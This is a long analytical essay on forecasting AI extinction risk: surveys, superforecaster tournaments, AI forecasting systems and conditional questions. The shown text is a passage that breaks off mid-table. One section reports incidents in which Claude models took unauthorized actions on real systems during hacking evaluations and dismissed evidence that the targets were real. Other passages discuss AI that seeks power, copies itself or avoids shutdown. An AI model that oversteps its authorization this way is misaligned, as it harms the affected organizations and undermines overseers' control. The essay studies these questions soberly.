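For the same reason, the 11 orders of magnitude partly exaggerate the disagreement. A superforecaster who says 1 in a billion and another who says 1 in a trillion both mean that extinction won't happen. But someone who says 37% disagrees substantially with someone who says 1 in a million. They answered the same question in the same format, so the wording can't be the only reason for the gap.

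### What better questions can and can't fix

Researchers can easily ask about extinction and disempowerment separately and specify a date for each. They can also ask everyone the same questions. In the AI Impacts survey, different people estimated the risk from AI in general and the risk from uncontrollable AI, so nobody could notice a conflict between their own answers. Researchers could also ask everyone for both a percentage and a "1 in X" figure, then have them reconcile the two. To measure non-response bias, AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently.

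Someone might eventually settle on 2% and be consistent, but the estimate could still be far too high or far too low. Researchers could find out which format gives more accurate estimates of lightning deaths because they know the true rate, but they can't check whether the same format works best for extinction.

Surveying more people doesn't solve this problem either. A larger sample measures researchers' beliefs more precisely, and averaging cancels out mistakes that point in different directions, but neither corrects mistakes that most respondents share. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey that followed the 2023 edition. Todd (2026) dates it to December 2024 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems,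 in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

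## Whether good forecasters can be trusted on extinction

Researchers can turn to proven forecasters instead of surveying more people. The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, took this approach to extinction. Its 169 participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, and later exchanged arguments with people from the other group. The organizers wanted to know whether the participants who were most accurate about the next few years would differ from the others in their forecasts for 2100.

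The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of debate barely changed either group's estimates. Superforecasters gave a higher chance, 2.13%, that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2100.

The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

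### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this difference could easily have been luck. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

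However, individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend line.

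This matters because neither formula is useful for estimating the probability of extinction. Both would put it at zero, since extinction has never happened. A forecaster could do well on most of the 38 questions by expecting nothing dramatic, and would give a low p(doom) out of the same habit, whether or not the danger was real.

### Why accuracy didn't favor high or low estimates

That habit doesn't seem to explain the low estimates, because the most accurate participants were no less worried than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

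The finding means only that knowing who did well on the 38 questions doesn't help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run forecasts. To show that it isn't, someone would need to know which long-run forecasts were right. The finding does weaken one argument for the lower figure, because participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, but those who were good at predicting actual events did not.

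A real connection could also have gone unnoticed. If half of the variation in accuracy scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, just below the roughly 0.15 needed to pass the usual test of significance with 169 people. The scores also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI, so a high score needn't indicate much understanding of AI.

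The short-term questions may have been the wrong ones for telling the two sides apart. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If two people make the same predictions for 2024, the events of that year can't show which of them is right about 2100.

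Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of an embarrassing result fell. That may be true, but the pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable AI should expect the next few years to look fairly normal.

Older forecasts don't settle whether good forecasters can be trusted on extinction. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past forecasts that covered ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too vague to grade, and the outcomes of others were hard to determine.

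The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

### The record on AI progress

Four of the XPT's resolved questions were about how soon AI would reach certain levels of ability. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

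| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition math problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four, so the evidence is closer in strength to a single result, which would favor the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

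The experts may also have done better on AI because they expect fast progress in technology generally. On climate technology, that expectation made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

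Still, the XPT wasn't the only failure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters expected much less progress than occurred. By the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

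Todd extends the record to October 2026. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. He expected faster progress than most of the panel on the first two measures below.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
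| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that progress on these tests is closer to multiplication than addition. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles a model's score, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

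The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but he thinks they came closer than most. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Their financial interest in optimism didn't make them very wrong in this case.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). AI seems to have solved one in September. One such surprise wouldn't show bad calibration, but forecasts have been missing for years, mostly in the same direction.

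### Does faster progress mean more danger?

People who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its danger, and the XPT's follow-up survey offers some evidence on this. It asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to fully replace human labor, which superforecasters considered 13% likely. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. The same superforecasters had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

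Even after both groups assumed the same rapid progress, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. The superforecasters' estimate may not really have risen, because the follow-up asked about extinction from any cause, which they had already put at 1% during the tournament without assuming anything about AI.

Most of the gap must therefore come from beliefs about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. XPT teams that gave low estimates often argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard, since millions live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. If this argument depends on limits to what AI could invent, then an AI winning an Olympiad medal years earlier than forecast is some reason to doubt it, though it doesn't refute it.

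Faster progress could also raise the risk by leaving less time to test AI systems or pass laws. But it should make some people less worried. Anyone who thought in 2022 that an AI able to solve famous math problems would soon cause a catastrophe has now seen such an AI arrive without causing one.

Surprising test scores don't always lead to surprises in the wider world. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

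A good record of forecasting AI capabilities may not even transfer to other questions about AI. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and he was roughly right about how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. His forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture were mostly wrong.

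Nardo argues that these other fields increasingly determine how AI will go. If so, having correctly predicted AI's rise isn't by itself a reason to trust someone's forecasts of extinction. Superforecasters have much better records on politics, but they would also need an accurate picture of what AI can do, which they have so far lacked.

### Asking AI models instead

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

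In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each of four models searches the web every week and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts. Models can answer far more questions than a human panel would tolerate.

Here are AIRO's first forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI, beside the answers that experts on the LEAP panel gave to a similar question a few months earlier:

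| By | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO's figure for 2100, 12.3%, is about six times what the XPT's superforecasters gave in 2022, and its figure for 2030 is 47 times theirs. These are estimates of the chance that AI kills at least 10% of people, not of the chance of extinction. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times as likely as extinction. If the same ratio applied to AIRO's 12.3%, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 2%.

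For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two must average 6%, so both are at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5's forecast. Agreement among the other three models is weak evidence that they are right, because all four come from two companies and were presumably trained on much of the same text, so they could easily share a mistake.

If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, that will be very weak evidence about which forecast was better. It will favor the LEAP experts' 0.3% over AIRO's 0.47% by a factor of only 1.002.

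### Are the models as good as superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) bases its case for taking these forecasts seriously largely on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. Some of the test's questions come from data series such as stock prices, and the others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, FRI reports that by July 2026 the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One of these systems, built by the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

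"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test couldn't rule out luck as the explanation for the remaining gap. The gap could still be real, especially if the comparison is noisy. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the result, but some of its objections are good. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that teams do better. It also says that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

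Copying is a particular problem for forecasts of extinction, because there is no informative market price to copy. A model that searches the web for the chance of an AI catastrophe will instead find Hinton's 10% to 20%, surveys of researchers and FRI's own reports. It may then just summarize the estimates that people hoped it would help to check.

Recent comparisons have removed some of the doubt about ordinary questions. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the spring of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

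The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he also works with a company that builds AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from August, found that nobody had tested claims that models match the best humans rigorously enough to rule out luck or leakage, in which a model finds the answer in material published after the forecast date.

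Even if the models have caught up with human forecasters, those forecasters' skill at predicting extinction is unproven. Forecasters can also score equally on ForecastBench and still have very different views of AI, as the sixfold gap between AIRO and the XPT's superforecasters shows.

### Forecasts that ForecastBench doesn't test

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He thinks the open problem is how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of question. He discusses three kinds that matter for AI policy: conditional forecasts, forecasts about causes, and forecasts of AI progress.

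About a year ago, FRI tested AI models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the models are still behind the best superforecasters.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. Suppose governments would ban superintelligence only after a frightening accident. The chance of a catastrophe might then be higher with a ban than without one, even if the ban made everyone safer. Forecasters could try to correct for this by using a model to forecast many combinations of circumstances, with and without an accident, and comparing cases that differ only in the ban. This would take people far too long, but a model can do it quickly. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

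Researchers can't rerun the real world to see what would have happened without the ban, but in a strategy game they can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. According to Alexander, FRI is using Freeciv, a free version of Civilization, for this. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes a benchmark that is set in a simulated world and can also score forecasts of rare events. If a disaster occurs in 3 of 1,000 replays from the same starting point, a forecast of 0.3% was about right, and one of 5% was far too high.

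P(doom) is hard to calibrate because there are no repeated trials. The game Freeciv provides them, but only for events inside the game. A model that learns to forecast rare disasters in Freeciv might be better at forecasting real ones. It might also have learned only the game's rules, and nobody knows the corresponding rules for superintelligence.

The third weakness affects AIRO most directly, because the risk it forecasts depends on how fast AI improves, which AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated. When each model's forecast was conditioned on faster progress over the next six months, at the 75th percentile of its own predictions, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to roughly 0.7%. But this adjustment relies on conditional forecasting, another skill the models have yet to demonstrate.

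## Whether nearer events can stand in for extinction

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, but people can check forecasts of earlier events that ought to change the extinction forecast. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% might say that it would rise to 20% if an AI system caused a major disaster by 2030, and fall to 9% if none did. By 2031, people would know which of the two estimates that person was committed to.

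The Cosmos Institute essay separates proximate estimates from ultimate ones. For COVID, the hospitalization rate was a proximate estimate, and the share of infected people who died was the ultimate one. For AI, the proximate estimates are things researchers can measure, such as how often a safety technique fails or under what conditions an AI model deceives people, and p(doom) is the ultimate estimate. Epidemiologists fed hospital data into models and tested them against actual deaths. The essay argues that no model connects laboratory findings about AI to extinction in this way. Researchers know, for example, that training an AI model on a narrow task can make it misbehave more broadly, but they can infer little from that about how governments will respond.

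The essay is right that nobody has a tested model, but anyone who changes their p(doom) after reading the news is still relying on a model, and it helps to write that model down.

### Finding events that would change people's minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes FRI's attempt to find nearer events that could stand in for extinction. FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, using the XPT's definition of extinction, and then named earlier events, at least 10% likely, that would change the estimate a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

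To rank the questions, the team calculated how much each answer would be expected to improve a person's logarithmic score on extinction, where 0 is perfect. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 2%. She gives some event a 20% chance and says that it would raise her estimate to 6%. Her estimate must then fall to 1% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. Her expected scores are

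without the answer: 0.02 ln(0.02) + 0.98 ln(0.98) = −0.098

with the answer: 0.2 × [0.06 ln(0.06) + 0.94 ln(0.94)] + 0.8 × [0.01 ln(0.01) + 0.99 ln(0.99)] = −0.090

The answer to this question is worth 0.008 to her, which is 8% of the maximum of 0.098 she would get from learning for certain whether extinction will happen.

After a quick screening, eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated a shortlist. The superforecasters put extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at 17%. These were the questions that scored highest with one group or the other, as a percentage of the maximum:

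| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
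| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI matches human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| AI investment is high, experts agree that alignment is very hard, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

For the superforecasters, the 2030 questions that came from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Popular questions about AI-made movies and chess scored almost zero for informativeness.

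The experts expected to learn least from the questions that will resolve soonest. Questions about 2030 scored 0.63% on average, compared with 5.9% for questions about later decades. Even the best 2030 question would remove only about 1% of the experts' uncertainty.

The rankings are also fragile. The question about AI shutting people out of their money and elections came second with superforecasters because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That works out to 25% of the maximum, and half of this person's p(doom) depended on the event. The other superforecasters thought the event more likely, but on average it would barely have changed their estimates. With so few people, no difference between any two questions was statistically significant.

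Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of four of the events. If all four happened, their average estimate would be about 11 times higher, and if none did, it would fall by about 70%. But that average had already risen from 0.25% to 0.94% since the first survey, because two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues don't know whether the news or the exercise changed those two people's minds. The rise was bigger than the change most of the shortlisted events were expected to cause.

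People can disagree even about whether an event should raise or lower the estimate. If no capable and aligned AI exists by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates by an average of 50%. The superforecasters would lower theirs slightly, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that nobody had managed to build very capable AI at all.

A high score shows that a person expects to learn a lot from an event, but the event may still be poor evidence. The forecaster in the example may be wrong that extinction would have a 6% chance after the event, and nobody could show her the mistake. FRI can check whether people change their estimates as they said they would. It suggests surveying participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, which would show, for example, whether someone who said they would triple their estimate did so.

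### Which forecasts people will live to score

In the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster than extinction, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

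FRI also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. For this question, respondents had to assume either slow progress, with AI still a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, with AI matching or beating the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Latest date for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
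| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | End of 2030 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | End of 2050 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | End of 2100 |

The forecast of the smaller disaster is by far the easiest of these to score. Experts give the disaster a 62% chance of happening at all and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Together, these figures imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035. A panel's answers to several questions like this could soon begin to form a track record.

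The catastrophe forecasts are much harder to score. At most one of the two progress columns will apply, so nobody will learn whether rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely, as the medians of 2% and 10% imply. Even the choice of column may depend on opinion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question from LEAP's first wave, which asked what percentage of panelists would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

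Suppose the smaller disaster does happen. It can't raise the experts' p(doom) by much, because they already expect it. The probability of extinction *and* the disaster can't be higher than the probability of extinction alone, so

P(extinction if the disaster happens) ≤ P(extinction) / P(disaster)

If someone gives the disaster a 62% chance, its happening can raise their p(doom) by a factor of at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6, so a p(doom) of 10% could rise no higher than 16%. An event with a 1% chance could in principle raise an estimate a hundredfold, but it will probably never happen. This makes it hard to find a nearer event that is both likely to occur and likely to change anyone's estimate much.

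A small disaster might reduce the risk. Some LEAP forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The top question in the superforecasters' ranking avoids this problem by counting only a disaster followed by an inadequate response.

Precise wording makes a question scorable but can leave out events that people had in mind. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

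### From small disasters to large ones

Another way to use nearer events is to count small disasters and extrapolate to large ones. Titotal calculated the 3 in a billion chance of extinction this way, using data on terrorist attacks. The calculation used a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor.

Suppose attacks become 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in the minimum number of deaths. If one attack in 100 kills at least 10 people, then one in 2,500 kills at least 100, and one in 62,500 kills at least 1,000. Going from 1,000 deaths to the whole human population takes about seven more tenfold steps, each of which divides the frequency by 25. If the true factor is 10 instead, the estimated frequency of extinction is about 600 times higher. titotal reports that for real attacks, the curve's exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the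 study period. Over seven steps, that range changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

The method works reasonably well for disasters only slightly larger than those on record. An insurer with data on thousands of attacks that each killed up to 1,000 people can make useful estimates about attacks that might kill 2,000.

AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to extrapolate reliably from them to extinction. If someone did so anyway, titotal thinks the result would probably be a very low chance of extinction, but it would apply only to today's technology, not to later systems. Similarly, no trend in the size of conventional bombs would have predicted the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, which was over a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the war.

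The deaths would also need to have a cause similar to that of extinction. LEAP forecasters thought the smaller disaster would most likely come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A power failure that kills 50 people is a good reason to worry about larger power failures, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI system would try to take control from humans. And if dangerous abilities arrive as suddenly as Soares expects, there may be few medium-sized disasters to count before extinction.

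### The 2026 break-ins as evidence

Counting deaths would also miss some of the most discussed warning signs of 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

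In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At first it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

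A worried reader can point to Anthropic's rerun of the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The misconfiguration also doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

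A skeptic can point out that the models were doing hacking exercises they had been assigned, with their usual cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the task. One outside company had built all four tests, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four independent model failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar draws the same lessons from them as from an earlier incident at OpenAI, which he describes as "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

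Tests of newer models give both readers a little support. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The improvement is large, but 30% is still high. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not show what they would do to a real company.

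Here is how the two readers might turn the incidents into likelihood ratios. The percentages are invented, and both readers start with a p(doom) of 10%.

| | Worried reader | Skeptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incidents like these if AI will cause extinction | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of incidents like these if it won't | 30% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.06 |
| New p(doom) | 25% | 10.5% |

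They can agree on every fact in Anthropic's assessment and still end up disagreeing more than they did before. They disagree about the second row, which is how often models would behave this way in a world where AI turns out fine. The skeptic thinks careless testing of capable hacking systems would produce such incidents in almost any world.

The worried reader's numbers also imply that a year without the incidents should have cut the estimate from 10% to about 1.6%. If the incidents had a 90% chance of happening in one kind of world and a 30% chance in the other, their absence would have favored safety by 7 to 1. A reader who wouldn't have accepted that reduction after a quiet year can't consistently claim a ratio of 3 now. People can easily exaggerate an event's importance after it happens, so it helps to ask for their conditional estimates beforehand, as FRI did.

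FRI's question about power-seeking AI came close to covering these incidents. It includes autonomous hacking among the behaviors that count, and the experts gave it a 54% chance of resolving positively by 2050. But it also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the system afterward, and there is no public sign that Anthropic did so.

Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate all four incidents, which may reveal more about why the models ignored the evidence they had. But choosing between the skeptic's 85% and the worried reader's 30% would require knowing how often such incidents happen in worlds where AI never causes extinction, and four transcripts from one world can't show that.

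The incidents are better evidence about whether safety tests predict how a model will behave outside them. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Researchers can improve those checks and see whether they predict the next failure, so this is one part of the missing model they can test.

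## Why evidence and debate have not closed the gap

The two readers of the 2026 break-ins ended up further apart because they disagreed about how strong the evidence was. But people can also stay far apart when they agree about that. Suppose one person puts the chance of AI extinction this century at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%. Both accept that a new finding is ten times as probable if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by ten:

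5%: odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19, or 34%

0.1%: odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999, or 1%

Their odds differed by a factor of 53 both before and after the finding, but the gap between their probabilities grew from about 5 percentage points to about 33.

If more findings of the same strength arrive, and each is independent of the others, the two people do eventually agree:

| Findings so far | Started at 5% | Started at 0.1% | Gap in percentage points |
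|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1 | 34% | 1% | 33 |
| 2 | 84% | 9% | 75 |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 91% | 9 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99% | 1 |

Shared evidence can overwhelm people's priors, though their disagreement may get much worse first. This happens if nobody starts at exactly 0% or 100%, if people roughly agree on how probable each finding would be if AI were going to cause extinction and if it were not, and if strong findings keep coming. For example, two people who disagree about whether a coin has two heads will agree after about 17 heads in a row, or after a single tail.

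Most of these conditions fail for AI extinction. Few people apart from Andreessen start at exactly 0%, but people who read about the break-ins couldn't agree on a likelihood ratio, and five years of survival favor a low estimate over a moderate one by a factor of at most 1.05. Many findings about AI also share a cause, such as better language models, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one.

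Arguments might help close the gap where new evidence doesn't, because a person can change their estimate after hearing a good argument they had overlooked. Researchers have tried to find out how often this happens.

### Months of paid debate

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament, the XPT, that offered participants money for persuading each other. The institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

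When FRI announced the results, several participants offered explanations for why the disagreement persisted. One said they had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed both people's minds, and had kept wanting to set up calls instead. Another suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". A third said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. The teammates were about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames.

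These are only a few people's recollections, but they suggest that the debate may have been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Scott Alexander also suspected that many participants were new to the arguments that AI could cause extinction, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions.

### Eight weeks with the other side

FRI tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would settle the matter. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

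The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They read background material, debated online and had a one-on-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

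| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried skeptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the other group. The gap between the two groups' medians, expressed as odds, narrowed from a factor of 333 to a factor of 208.

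The debate did little to produce even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because the public and policymakers were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which is the kind of reason the organizers were hoping for. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typo.

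Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the result, because each group could summarize the other's case well. The concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought extinction would take many unlikely steps, considered killing everyone very hard and saw the arguments for extinction risk as mostly theoretical. The skeptics knew that the concerned participants considered alignment unsolved and that they thought AI systems with very different goals might all seek power.

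However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics left out an argument when they listed the concerned group's best ones. The missing argument, which came first on the concerned group's own list, was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. This matters because counting the steps needed for survival, rather than the steps needed for disaster, tends to produce a much higher p(doom).

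The definition of catastrophe wasn't the main cause of the gap either. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, a question that doesn't depend on whether a few people survive, the two groups' medians were still 1% and 32%.

The organizers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the results can't show how far less committed people would have moved. But they do suggest that comment threads alone don't explain the XPT's failure to close the gap.

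### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best ones, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030.

The question that would most often bring opponents together was about METR, the independent evaluator. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Here is its effect on a typical pair of opponents, under the pseudonyms that Rosenberg and colleagues gave them:

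| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
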